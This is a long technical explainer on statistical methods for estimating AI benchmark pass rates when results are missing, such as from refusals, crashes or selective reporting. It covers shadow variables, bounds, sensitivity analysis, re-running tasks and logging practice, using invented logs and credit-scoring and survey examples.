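Suppose one characteristic satisfies exclusion given repayment and the other characteristics. Characteristics affect acceptance only through the score, so the score can't depend on this one. If it did, the chance of acceptance would change with the characteristic too. But the score is the most accurate available, so the bank would leave the characteristic out only if including it didn't improve accuracy. A characteristic that helps the bank predict repayment therefore can't be a valid shadow variable.

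The proof assumes that the bank and the analyst care about the same outcome in the same population, and that only the score and random noise determine acceptance. "Most accurate" means the most accurate of the formulas the bank considers.

Bücker developed the theorem after reanalysing a German bank's records, which he and two colleagues had first studied in 2013. The bank received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The 2013 study used the number of months at the applicant's current address as the shadow variable, because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance (p = 0.939). But time at the address barely predicted default either, with a relevance statistic of 0.33 against the conventional threshold of 10.

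None of the bank's 13 characteristics was a better shadow variable. Four showed no significant link to acceptance, but their relevance was at most 3.0. Only the credit bureau score passed the relevance threshold, at 16.8, but it was also the third-strongest predictor of acceptance. The 2013 study estimated that a good borrower's odds of acceptance were 939 times a bad borrower's. Bücker's likelihood-based range for that figure is about 1.6 to 630,000.

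A much larger example covers 1,839,397 applications to the lender Lending Club from 2014, of which it funded 223,102. All six recorded characteristics were significantly linked to funding. The most relevant was the credit score, which was about five times as strongly related to funding as to repayment.

This last ratio depends on how the analyst codes the score. Lending Club rejected nearly everyone below a fixed credit score. A straight line can't represent such a cutoff, so coding the score that way made it look equally related to funding and repayment. Time and token limits in AI evaluations are also cutoffs, so an analyst who checks whether human time affects reporting should group tasks into bands of human time.

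These screens test whether a characteristic is related to acceptance without accounting for repayment, which is unknown for rejected applicants. A valid shadow variable can fail such a test because it is related to the outcome, which in turn affects reporting, so a failed screen doesn't prove that exclusion fails. In the original invented log, where exclusion holds by construction, the reference model's result would fail with a chi-squared statistic of about 50. Bücker found the same effect in simulations and treats the screens as consistent with the theorem, not as proof of it.

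He identifies three gaps in which a valid shadow variable might still exist:

- **Formulas.** A characteristic may affect the outcome in a way that the selector's formula can't represent. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the square of a variable, but the selector used only straight lines. The square was relevant and had almost no link to selection.
- **Outcomes.** The selector may be predicting something other than the outcome the analyst wants to know.
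- **Populations.** The selector may have built its score using a different group of cases.

Exceptions to the scoring rule, such as a manager approving an application by hand, make exclusion harder to satisfy rather than creating a fourth gap, because they give characteristics another way to affect acceptance.

A selector that misses only part of a variable's effect doesn't help much either. As Bücker gradually made less of a variable's effect available to the selector, the variable's relevance stayed about 1.3 times its link to selection while he tested a form the selector could use, but jumped to hundreds of times or more when he tested a form it could not use.

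The theorem applies directly to an evaluator who saves money by skipping tasks that a prediction model expects the AI to fail. A task feature that improves those predictions cannot be a shadow variable. Given the features, neither the prediction score nor the noise depends on the outcome, so the skipped results are missing at random. An analyst who has all the features can adjust for them as covariates, except at feature values where the evaluator skips nearly every task.

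A safety classifier fits the theorem less well because it predicts harm rather than success, which is Bücker's second gap. A variable could help predict whether the model passes a chemistry task without helping the classifier predict whether the task is dangerous. That variable could still fail exclusion if difficult tasks also tend to look dangerous.

The theorem assumes that the selector has to predict Y from other information, so it does not cover a developer that has already seen the results. Such a developer may not need Z, even if Z predicts Y very well. Exclusion is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because the developer may use Z for another reason, such as comparing its model with a rival. A developer that stops weak-looking runs early is an intermediate case, since it has seen part of the attempt and is predicting the rest.

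### Why automatic searches do not settle the matter

Some statistical methods choose a shadow variable automatically. Chen, Shao and Fang (2021), in *Instrument search in pseudo-likelihood approach for nonignorable nonresponse*, search a given set of covariates for one. They assume a formula for how the outcome depends on the covariates but none for the reporting probability. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, the search makes a correct choice with enough data. Zhao describes related methods that choose the shadow variable together with a formula for the outcome or for reporting.

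A search can reject a candidate shadow variable only if the candidate's assumptions conflict with the log. In the invented log where failures are reported at rates of 60% and 46%, using the reference model's result as the shadow variable fits the data perfectly but gives the wrong answer, so a search limited to that log cannot reject it. With more covariates, the assumed formula for the outcome reveals some conflicts, but the choice of shadow variable then depends on that formula being right.

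A search also fails if none of the candidates is a valid shadow variable. This may happen when crashes follow difficulty, because most candidates in an evaluation log measure difficulty in some way.

A variable can satisfy exclusion and still be useless. Bücker points out that the 2021 method's criterion approaches zero for any variable that satisfies exclusion, whether or not it predicts the outcome. A column of random numbers would pass, and the method would have ranked months at the current address highly in the German bank's data, despite that variable's relevance of 0.33.

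An analyst will usually learn more by finding out why each result is missing. A refusal usually comes with the policy area that triggered it. UK AISI warns that the policy area is lost when a fallback model answers, although Anthropic's current response format has a field for it. An evaluator who plans to correct for refusals should check before the run that the log keeps this field.

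## What can be said when the conditions hold only in part?

If a shadow variable has too few values to determine the average score, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest averages that fit the log. If exclusion is doubtful, the analyst can calculate how large a violation would have to be to change a conclusion.

### The lowest and highest averages

Chen and colleagues keep exclusion but drop completeness, so several sets of reporting probabilities may fit the log. They look for the sets that give the lowest and highest average outcomes. As before, w(y) is the number of missing results with outcome y for each reported one. The calculation is

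minimise, then maximise: Σ y × P(R=1, Y=y) × (1 + w(y))

subject to: Σ P(R=1, Y=y, Z=z) × w(y) = P(R=0, Z=z) for every z

and: w(y) ≥ 0 for every y

where the sums run over the possible outcomes. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly. With covariates, the analyst solves it for each value of X and averages the results over all tasks.

Every average between the two ends of the range is also consistent with the log, so narrowing the range requires another assumption. Adding more tasks doesn't narrow it, and Bücker uses this to distinguish such a range from a confidence set that is wide because relevance is low.

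For a pass-or-fail outcome and a relevant Z, the equations have one solution and the two ends coincide. The program becomes useful with partial credit. In the earlier log with full, half and zero marks, a two-valued Z left a range of 62.5% to 69.9%. These are the solutions at the two ends:

| | Lowest average | Highest average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 62.5% | 69.9% | 65.5% |
| Share of full marks reported | 86.5% | 95.6% | 90% |
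| Share of half marks reported | 100% | 29.0% | 50% |
| Share of zero marks reported | 37.2% | 100% | 50% |

The highest average requires the log to contain every zero but less than a third of the half marks, which would be a strange pattern of loss. An analyst who is confident that zeros are at least as likely to go missing as half marks can add the condition w(0) ≥ w(½) to the program. The range then shrinks to between 62.5% and 65.5%. This assumption is weaker than assuming a logistic curve, which gave a single, wrong answer of 63.8%.

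More reference models also help. Chen and colleagues write separate equations for each one, so exclusion must hold for each model's results on their own but not for the combined results. Two pass-or-fail reference models then give three independent equations instead of four, which can still be enough for a three-level score.

All of these results depend on the reported outcomes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study the case where an analyst has verdicts from language models but no true labels. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, the true share of positives could be anything from 0% to 100%, even assuming that verdicts tend to be higher for true positives. An evaluator who asks five automatic graders about the missing tasks therefore learns little from their agreement without some reported outcomes, or other outside information,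 to calibrate them.

### Estimating the ends of the range

Sampling error can leave the program's equations with no solution, as in the earlier log that divided the reference model's failures into near misses and clear failures. Also, when several solutions are almost tied for the lowest average, sampling a few different tasks can change which one is lowest, so the estimated end of the range does not vary smoothly with the data.

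Chen and colleagues deal with the missing solutions by allowing the equations to be slightly wrong, at a price. Their estimate of the lower end is

Σ y × P(R=1, Y=y) + min { Σ y × P(R=1, Y=y) × w(y) + K × D }

where D is the total absolute error in the equations and each w(y) must lie between 0 and K. For the upper end, the analyst maximises and subtracts the penalty instead.

K is both the penalty for an error and a cap on w(y). If K is too small, the cap can exclude the true value of w(y). In the earlier log with 5% of failures reported, there were 19 missing failures for each reported one, so a K of 10 would have been too low. A K larger than necessary makes the estimate noisier. Chen and colleagues try increasing values of K and stop at the first one that passes a check on whether the best solution fits under the cap.

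The near-ties also affect confidence intervals. The ordinary bootstrap repeatedly draws logs of the original size with replacement and recalculates the estimate each time. It can fail here because it mostly reproduces variation around the solution that fit the original sample best. Subsampling draws much smaller logs without replacement and rescales the results, which captures the switching between solutions.

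In a simulation with six-level ratings and a two-valued Z, many solutions tied for the lower end. The bootstrap's 90% upper confidence bound for that end was correct only 82% of the time, while its lower bound was correct 95% of the time. With subsampling, both bounds were correct close to 90% of the time.

Those coverage tests used between 50,000 and a million observations, far more than most AI benchmarks have. For a log of 1,000 tasks, one of the suggested rules gives subsamples of 100. In the example with half marks, such a subsample would contain about two reported zeros on tasks the reference model passed, so the interval might be unreliable.

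### When no failure is ever reported

Suppose a developer publishes 90% of its model's passes and none of its failures. The true outcomes are the same as in the original log.

| | Reference model passed | Reference model failed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 360 | 135 | 495 |
| Reported failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing results | 140 | 365 | 505 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

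The program as Chen and colleagues write it doesn't work on this log, because it assumes that every outcome has some chance of being reported. With no reported failures to multiply, the equations would be 360 × w(1) = 140 and 135 × w(1) = 365, which contradict each other. The analyst has to add the unknown numbers of missing failures, F₁ and F₀, directly:

360 × w(1) + F₁ = 140

135 × w(1) + F₀ = 365

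All three unknowns must be zero or more. The top equation then limits w(1) to 140/360, or 0.389. Put differently, 360 × (1 + w(1)) is the total number of passes on the 500 tasks the reference model passed, so it can't exceed 500. The pass rate over all tasks is therefore at most 0.495 × 1.389, or 68.75%. (This is also the uncorrected pass rate in the original log, but only by coincidence.)

The pass rate is between 49.5% and 68.75%, compared with worst-case bounds of 49.5% to 100%. The exclusion condition narrows the range because it requires missing passes to have the same mix of reference-model results as reported passes, 72.7% of which are on tasks the reference model also passed. The reference model passed only 140 of the missing tasks, so there can be at most about 192 missing passes.

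A more relevant reference model lowers the cap. If it passed 90% of the tasks the evaluated model passes and 10% of those it fails, the cap would be 60%, compared with 91.7% for the weak reference model from earlier. The lower end stays at 49.5% however good the reference model is, because the developer may have published every pass.

If the analyst knows that the developer published every pass, for instance because a script did so automatically, every missing task is a failure. The pass rate is then exactly 49.5%, and no correction is needed.

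Sampling error is easy to handle in this example because the same equation sets the cap in almost every sample. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end widens the range to about 46% to 72%.

### The customer-service experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations from the online retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. The researchers then simulated which customers would leave a rating. They paired each conversation with a randomly chosen description of a person and prompted a language model to play that person and estimate how likely they would be to respond. They did this with three language models in turn.

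The shadow variables were also language models' answers. The researchers ran 12 types of prompt on three models, combining three perspectives with four ratings. They asked each model to take the perspective of the particular customer, a typical customer or a neutral service auditor. From each perspective, the model gave a five-point score for overall quality, for whether the customer achieved their goal or for how well the system handled the request, or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system had resolved the problem.

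Relevance was moderate. The average rank correlation between a prompt's answers and the human ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.39.

Because the researchers knew the missing ratings, they could test exclusion by checking whether the answers were related to reporting among conversations with the same human rating. The test rejected exclusion at the 5% level in about a quarter of the combinations of prompt and models, so exclusion did not hold exactly in every case. But the violations were small. Among conversations with the same rating, the average gap between the highest and lowest reporting probabilities was below 4.5 percentage points for every prompt.

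The estimated range for the average rating was 0.23 points wide, compared with 2.05 points for the worst-case bounds. Its midpoint was off by 0.06 points on average, about 41% less than the error of the classical methods, which included dropping the missing ratings, predicting them from the reported ones, and Heckman's selection model.

This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because none of the alternatives was another shadow variable method, such as GMM. Those that used the language model's answer treated it as an ordinary covariate, and Heckman's model had no missingness instrument. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often the range contained the true average in this experiment, which matters more for a range than the error of its midpoint.

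The width comparison partly reflects the unusual distribution of ratings. Only 2 of the 3,300 conversations had a rating of 1, but the worst-case lower bound assumes that every missing conversation did. If neither of those two ratings is reported, the program can't give any missing conversation a rating of 1, just as it couldn't count missing tasks as failures in the log with no reported failures. The range is then narrower than the evidence justifies.

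Auditor prompts gave the narrowest ranges on average, and yes-or-no questions did better than five-point scores. Prompts that described the customer could predict ratings better but were also more likely to reflect the customer's willingness to respond. For an AI evaluation, this suggests asking a grader a narrow factual question, such as whether the code meets a stated requirement, rather than asking for its general impression.

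The experiment offers little evidence that exclusion holds in AI evaluations. Its outcomes are satisfaction ratings, the missingness is simulated, and the language models could read every conversation in full, unlike a grader faced with blocked or interrupted runs. Choosing the simulated customers at random also removed any natural link between the conversation and the customer's personality. In real data, such a link could violate exclusion.

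### How badly would exclusion have to fail?

Chen and colleagues extend the program to allow limited violations of exclusion. Let u(z, y) be the number of missing results per reported one among tasks with outcome y and reference-model result z. Under exclusion, u(z, y) equals w(y) for every z. The extended program requires only that

e^(−ρ) × w(y) ≤ u(z, y) ≤ e^ρ × w(y)

Here ρ measures how strongly exclusion is violated and is unrelated to Bücker's relevance parameter. If ρ is 0, exclusion holds exactly. If e^ρ is 1.5, the odds that a result is missing can be up to 50% higher for one group of tasks than for all tasks with the same outcome. The missing results must still add up to the right total in each column, and w(y) must be the average of u(z, y) over the reported results with outcome y.

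For the original log, the pass rates that fit are:

| Largest factor e^ρ | Range of pass rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% |
| 1.1 | 53.7% to 56.2% |
| 1.25 | 51.9% to 57.9% |
| 1.5 | 49.5% to 60.5% |
| 2 | 49.5% to 66.6% |
| 2.5 | 49.5% to 77.5% |

At a factor of 2.5, the range is as wide as the worst-case bounds, so the shadow variable no longer adds anything.

Suppose a rival model has a fully reported pass rate of 60% on the same tasks. The corrected estimate of 55% puts the evaluated model below it, and this ranking holds until the factor reaches about 1.46. At that point, the log could contain 65% of failures and 85% of passes on tasks the reference model passed, and 54% of failures and 76% of passes on tasks it failed. These differences are not extreme, and the two violations worked through earlier, from faults on hard tasks and from a developer watching a rival's results, both have a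 larger factor of about 1.55. An analyst who thinks either violation is likely can't be sure of the ranking.

Sampling error reduces the margin further. If the analyst compares the rival with a one-sided 95% confidence limit on the upper end, rather than the upper end itself, the ranking becomes uncertain at a factor of roughly 1.2.

A shadow variable with low relevance is also much more sensitive to violations of exclusion. In the earlier log with the weak reference model, a factor of only 1.05 gives a range of 49.5% to 61.0%, so a tiny failure of exclusion is enough to reverse the ranking even before considering sampling error.

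We can't determine the true value of ρ from the log, although we may be able to rule out some small values. In the customer-service experiment, where about half the ratings were missing, a gap of 4.5 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. That gives a rough sense of scale, but ρ has to cover the largest violation, not the average one. A better guide would be an AI evaluation whose missing outcomes later became known, such as the rescored airline conversations on the HAL leaderboard.

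An analyst can report the value at which the conclusion changes instead of defending one value. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) applies this idea in an index of the smallest departure from ignorable missingness that could produce a chosen amount of bias. Yang and Chen do something similar for hidden model variants. One leaderboard claim they examine still holds with up to eight variants if the variants' scores have a correlation of at least 0.56. They suggest that leaderboard operators publish the whole curve with its assumptions.

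Some conclusions don't need this analysis. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict individual people's answers, found 117 differences between conditions with confidence intervals that excluded zero. It then allowed each missing model answer to be anything from perfect to completely wrong. Fifteen of the differences could now be zero, but the other 102 remained clear without any assumption about why answers were missing.

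### Tilting the outcome distribution

An older form of sensitivity analysis needs no shadow variable. Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein developed it in the 1990s, and the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) sets it out for medical trials. The analyst assumes a value for how strongly missingness depends on the outcome, calculates the result, and repeats this for other values. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the assumption is

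odds of a pass among missing tasks = e^α × odds of a pass among reported tasks

This is called exponential tilting. The parameter α is the log odds ratio OR(1) from earlier, so e^(−α) is the ratio of a failure's odds of being missing to a pass's odds. For the original log, this gives:

| Odds ratio e^(−α) | Pass rate among missing tasks | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| 3 | 42.3% | 61.3% |
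| 3.7 | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 19.6% | 55.0% |
| 30 | 6.8% | 51.4% |

Robins (2015), in *Non-ignorable Missing Data*, stresses that every value of α is compatible with the observed data. He sees having to assume a value as an advantage, because otherwise an arbitrary formula often determines it. But he calls α "a lousy sensitivity parameter", since experts find it hard to give a plausible range for an odds ratio. For a pass-or-fail log, the pass rate among the missing tasks is easier to discuss. The model ranks below the 60% rival if it would have passed fewer than 37.5% of them.

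Tilting requires the analyst to judge how strongly missingness depends on the outcome. With a shadow variable, the analyst can estimate that from the log, but has to judge instead how much missingness depends on Z once the outcome is known. Relaxing the exclusion condition by a factor of 1.25 gave a range of 51.9% to 57.9%. To get the same range from tilting, the analyst would need to know that the odds ratio was between about 5 and 23. Few evaluators could justify those limits directly, so a roughly valid and relevant shadow variable is worth having. Without one, tilting is more honest than using a variable with no good argument for exclusion.

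The rival may have missing results too. The National Research Council recommends varying α separately for each arm of a trial. The same applies to two AI models, because there is no reason to expect the same value when their developers use different classifiers or have different reporting habits. Suppose the rival's 60% came from 540 passes and 360 failures, with another 100 results missing. If those 100 are missing at random, the rival moves ahead once the evaluated model's odds ratio exceeds 3.7. If the same odds ratio applies to both models, it has to exceed 7.9.

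Outside information can limit the range of α. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) considers a prediction model used in a new population with no recorded outcomes, and uses knowledge of how common the outcome is there to choose plausible tilts. Similarly, an evaluator might know the overall score of the same weights without a safety classifier, even if the developer hasn't released results for individual tasks.

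*Incorporating prior beliefs about selection bias into the analysis of randomized trials* (Scharfstein, Daniels and Robins, 2003) turns the range into a single answer by giving each value of the parameter a prior probability. If an evaluator thought odds ratios of 1, 3 and 9 equally likely, the average pass rate would be 61.7%. A single answer may suit someone who has to make a decision, but it depends heavily on those probabilities, and without a shadow variable, adding more tasks to the log can't correct them.

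Counting all missing results as failures is the extreme case in which α goes to minus infinity. Smoking cessation trials have a similar convention of counting dropouts as smokers. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) includes that convention as one case in a wider sensitivity analysis. In the paper's two trials, the size and statistical significance of the treatment effects changed considerably under quite extreme assumptions about the missing participants.

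Tilting does not work when the log contains no failures. The odds of a pass among reported tasks are then infinite and stay infinite when multiplied by any positive number, so every finite α gives a pass rate of 100% among the missing tasks. The analyst has to specify that rate directly or use a shadow variable to limit it.

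## When is it better to re-run the missing tasks?

An AI evaluator can often get a missing outcome by running the task again, whereas a survey researcher can rarely get an answer from someone who has refused to give one. Re-running even a small random sample of the missing tasks can give a more precise estimate of the pass rate than using a shadow variable, and it doesn't require the exclusion assumption.

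### Re-running a random quarter

The method is called two-phase sampling. It comes from a 1946 paper on postal surveys, republished in part as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004). In the original design, as described in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018), researchers mail a cheap questionnaire to everyone, then send interviewers to a random subset of the people who didn't reply. The Census Bureau does something similar for the American Community Survey. According to the research organisation NORC, it tries mail and telephone, then selects a subsample of the households that still haven't answered.

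Suppose an evaluator re-runs a random sample of 70 of the 280 missing tasks in the original log. On average 13.75 would pass, so suppose 14 do. Each re-run task represents four missing tasks, which gives an estimated 56 passes among the missing tasks and an overall pass rate of (495 + 56)/1,000, or 55.1%.

Kim (2024), in *Statistics in Survey Sampling*, gives the variance of this estimate. If the tasks are a small sample from a much larger population, it is

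variance = S²/n + (W × Sₘ²/n) × (1/ν − 1)

Here n is the number of tasks, W is the share with missing results, and ν is the share of those that the evaluator re-runs. S² is the variance of the outcome across all tasks, and Sₘ² is its variance across the missing ones. For a pass-or-fail outcome, S² is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, and Sₘ² is 0.196 × 0.804, or 0.158. The variance is therefore

0.2475/1,000 + (0.28 × 0.158/1,000) × 3 = 0.00038

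and its square root is 0.0195, a standard error of 1.95 points.

| Method | Standard error | Standard error for these 1,000 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run all 280 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Re-run 140 | 1.71 | 0.66 |
| Re-run 70 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| Re-run 35 | 2.36 | 1.76 |
| Shadow variable, no re-runs | 2.45 | 1.88 |

Re-running about 31 of the missing tasks would work as well as using the shadow variable. The shadow variable approach requires a reference model's results on all 1,000 tasks, although these may already exist from other work.

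Kim also derives the most efficient share to re-run on a fixed budget:

ν = √[(cost per original run / cost per re-run) × Sₘ²/(S² − W × Sₘ²)]

In the invented log, the last fraction is 0.78. If a re-run costs the same as an original run, the best share of missing tasks to re-run is 88%. That share falls to a quarter only if a re-run costs about 12 times as much, perhaps because an engineer has to repair each task's environment by hand. The formula assumes that the evaluator could spend the savings on more tasks. A fixed benchmark has no more tasks to add, so the evaluator should re-run as many of the missing ones as the budget allows.

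### Using a reference model as well

A reference model's results can make the estimate from the re-runs more precise, again without the exclusion assumption. The reference model passed 90 of the 280 missing tasks and failed 190. If the evaluator draws 33 re-runs from the 90 and 37 from the 190, then weights each group's pass rate by the group's size, the standard error for these 1,000 tasks falls from 1.15 to 0.98 points. The reference model is only an ordinary covariate here, so a poor one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

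The re-runs also reveal some of the missing outcomes, so they allow a test of exclusion, though the test is weak in small samples. In the earlier log where faults followed difficulty, the reference model passed 27% of the reported failures but only 17% of the missing ones. Re-running a quarter of the missing tasks would produce about 57 failures. The expected gap would then be only about 1.7 standard errors, so the test would miss the violation about half the time or more. The data are still worth keeping, because several evaluations together could show whether a reference model is a safe shadow variable when re-runs are impossible.

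### When a second run doesn't help

**The model refuses again.** Survey statisticians call people who never respond the "hard core", and Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, proposes estimators for samples that contain them. With a one-in-four sample, each repeated refusal represents four tasks and adds 0.4 points to the width of the worst-case bounds. Ten refusals among the 70 re-runs would leave a range of 4 points before sampling error, down from 28. If the model refuses nearly all 70, the range will barely narrow.

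Retrying until a result arrives can be worse than leaving the gap, because it hides the missing results without removing the bias. Suppose a model passes a task 60% of the time, and a classifier interrupts half of the successful runs but none of the failed ones. Of every 100 runs, 30 are reported as passes, 40 are reported as failures and 30 give no result. The reported pass rate is 30/70, or 43%. If the software retries each interrupted run until it gets a result, the log has no gaps, but the pass rate is still 43%. Re-running removes the bias only if the cause of the gap is gone.

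**The model has changed.** A developer may withdraw a model or update it under the same name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that providers silently redirect model names to new versions, so an evaluator needs the date of each run. Developers also change safeguards, as Anthropic did with one of Fable 5's within two days of release. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 allows some searches for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked, so it may well answer tasks missing from a Fable 5 log, but those answers would come from a different model.

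An unchanged model can give a different result when a task is re-run. This is harmless if the evaluator wants the average pass rate over repeated runs and the conditions are the same. To check the conditions, the evaluator can also re-run some of the reported tasks. If their pass rate differs from the original by more than chance would explain, the new results shouldn't be combined with the original ones.

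**An outsider can't reproduce the run.** Some benchmarks keep their tasks private, and published results often omit the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. Among some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, and 95.6% lacked the limit on output tokens. If a re-run uses a higher limit, the model might finish tasks that it could not finish in the original run.

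If a developer that dropped results also chooses which 70 missing tasks to re-run, it can choose ones its model is likely to pass. If those 70 included 40 of the 55 missing passes, the estimate would be 65.5%. An outsider should draw the sample after the developer has fixed the list of missing tasks, and the developer should have to account for every task drawn.

Survey offices have a milder version of this problem when late replies arrive from people outside the subsample. Thompson and colleagues explain that these replies should be left out for the estimate to be unbiased, because the subsample already represents those people. But survey managers hate discarding data, so the Census Bureau team includes the replies and tries to keep them rare by drawing the subsample late. In the invented log, suppose a developer finds 15 more passes among the tasks outside the sample. Adding them to the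 reported results and weighting the re-runs to represent the remaining 265 tasks would raise the expected estimate from 55% to 56.2%.

### Testing without safeguards

If a safety classifier caused the refusals, the obvious solution is to re-run the tasks with the classifier off. This measures what the model can do, not what a user of the product receives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses tests of Mythos 5 to measure what the model can do and tests of Fable 5 to measure what users receive.

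An evaluator could keep Fable's results on the tasks it answered and add Mythos's results on a random sample of those it refused. This works if the safeguards don't affect Fable's performance unless they trigger. Anthropic's launch statement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, supports that assumption. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic considered Fable's performance in those sessions effectively the same as Mythos's. The evaluator could test the assumption on a particular benchmark by re-running some of the answered tasks on Mythos.

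The fallback model's answers are a poor substitute for the missing ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing software exploits, and that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because its classifiers send those tasks to Opus 4.8.

Turning off a classifier doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training. Developers sometimes train a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses, and Anthropic used one in part of its behavioural testing. But further training changes the weights, so the helpful-only version's results may differ from what the original model would have done if it hadn't refused.

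Lack of access is the main obstacle to re-running missing tasks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent evaluators therefore couldn't test it. UK AISI was an exception, and the system card includes its cybersecurity tests. A developer could run a short list of tasks that an outsider has drawn at random, without giving the outsider access to the model. The outsider would then have to trust the reported results or ask for the transcripts.

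### Using the number of attempts

Evaluation software often retries failed runs, much as survey interviewers call back people they couldn't reach. Records of these attempts are known as callback data. *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (Miao, Li and Sun, 2021) shows how to use them to adjust for results that never arrive.

Suppose the software retried all 280 missing tasks in the invented log once and got 120 more results:

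| | First attempt | Second attempt | Never reported (unknown to the analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 495 | 45 | 10 |
| Failures | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| Total | 720 | 120 | 160 |

The analyst knows the total of 160 but not how many are passes. One traditional approach assumes that people who never respond resemble those who respond late. Here, 37.5% of the late results are passes. Applying that rate to the other 160 tasks gives 60 more passes and an overall pass rate of 60%. This is 5 points too high because the second attempt, like the first, lost failures more often than passes.

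The callback data alone don't identify the answer. There are five unknowns, namely the true pass rate and the reporting probabilities for passes and failures on each attempt, but only four independent numbers in the log. Miao and colleagues add an assumption called stableness of resistance. It requires the odds of getting a result to be higher for a pass than for a failure by the same factor on both attempts. If m is the number of passes among the 160 tasks, then

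[495/(45 + m)] ÷ [225/(235 − m)] = [45/m] ÷ [75/(160 − m)]

The only solution between 0 and 160 is m = 10, which makes both sides equal to 9. The pass rate is (495 + 45 + 10)/1,000, or 55%.

With covariates, the analyst can estimate the reporting probabilities by GMM. The key moment condition is that two estimates of the number of passes missing after the first attempt should agree. The first attempt reported 495 passes, each with a 90% chance of being reported, which implies 495 × 0.1/0.9 = 55 missing passes. The second attempt reported 45 of the missing passes, each with a 9/11 chance of being reported, which implies 45 ÷ (9/11) = 55.

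The standard error in this example is only about 1.65 points, so the bigger risk is that the assumption is wrong. Suppose the first attempt was selective, but a random outage during the second meant that only 40% of passes and 40% of failures were recorded. The log would gain 22 passes and 90 failures, and the method would return 51.9%, whereas treating the second attempt as a random sample would give the correct 55%. The analyst can't tell from the data which approach is right, so they have to know what happened on each attempt.

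Miao and colleagues consider the assumption plausible when the attempts are close together and the reason for not responding hasn't changed. They applied the method to the US Consumer Expenditure Survey and found signs that households with high housing costs were less likely to respond. An immediate retry with the same settings seems an even better case, but AI evaluations have two complications:

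- A classifier that reads only the prompt may block the same tasks every time. The second attempt then adds no results, while the method requires every outcome to have some chance of arriving on each of the first two attempts.
- Tasks differ in how likely they are to trigger a refusal. The first attempt removes many of the tasks that rarely trigger one, so the factor can change on the second attempt even though the software hasn't.

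### What a log has to keep

A correction needs information that evaluators often discard. The log should contain every task attempted, including those that crashed, and the reason for each missing result. It should also show which model answered and the rule for excluding tasks. The log should include the date the evaluator set that rule, because a rule set before the results came in can't depend on how the model did. The evaluator should also keep the reference models' results for individual tasks, along with the number and dates of all attempts.

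Finding out why a task is missing can take some work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, distinguish direct refusals from "soft" ones, in which a model stops working without explanation. They recommend logging everything the agent received, each step it took, and the grader's input, instructions and decision.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched cybersecurity tests for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. Their example also filters out incomplete runs before the analysis. This is reasonable for studying how agents behave, and they advise that the right treatment depends on the purpose, but an analyst estimating a pass rate needs to count those runs.

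Two audits give an idea of how much evaluators disclose. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones. Reuel and colleagues checked which fields were filled in across their much larger collection.

| What the log needs | Closest finding in the audits |
|---|---|
| Every task attempted | 1 of 8 agent papers fully specified the benchmark version, task subset and grader; 7 did so partly |
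| Reason for each missing result | 1 of 8 agent papers gave a full breakdown of failures; 3 gave a partial one and 4 gave none |
| Which model answered | No figure on fallbacks |
| Exclusion rule and its date | 0.0% of benchmark records linked to a preregistered plan |
| Reference models' results by task | No figure |

These figures are rough guides. One person scored the twelve papers, relying partly on abstracts and code repositories, and the papers introduce benchmarks rather than report results for the latest models. The preregistration field comes from the Evaluation Cards format, so few evaluators would have had a reason to fill it in. A setting missing from the larger collection may be recorded in a paper or log that the collection doesn't include.

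Still, developers appear to disclose less than independent evaluators. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent records contained 16.6% of them on average. Outsiders also rarely have a second set of results to compare, because 98.2% of all pairs had been reported by only one party.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they suggest that the software record the details automatically. Their template includes counts of refusals, timeouts and environment errors. These totals are enough for worst-case bounds, but a shadow variable correction requires a list of the missing tasks. Their code also writes its record at the end of a run, so a run that crashes leaves no record. The software should create a row for each task before the first attempt begins, then fill in the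 outcome or the reason there isn't one.
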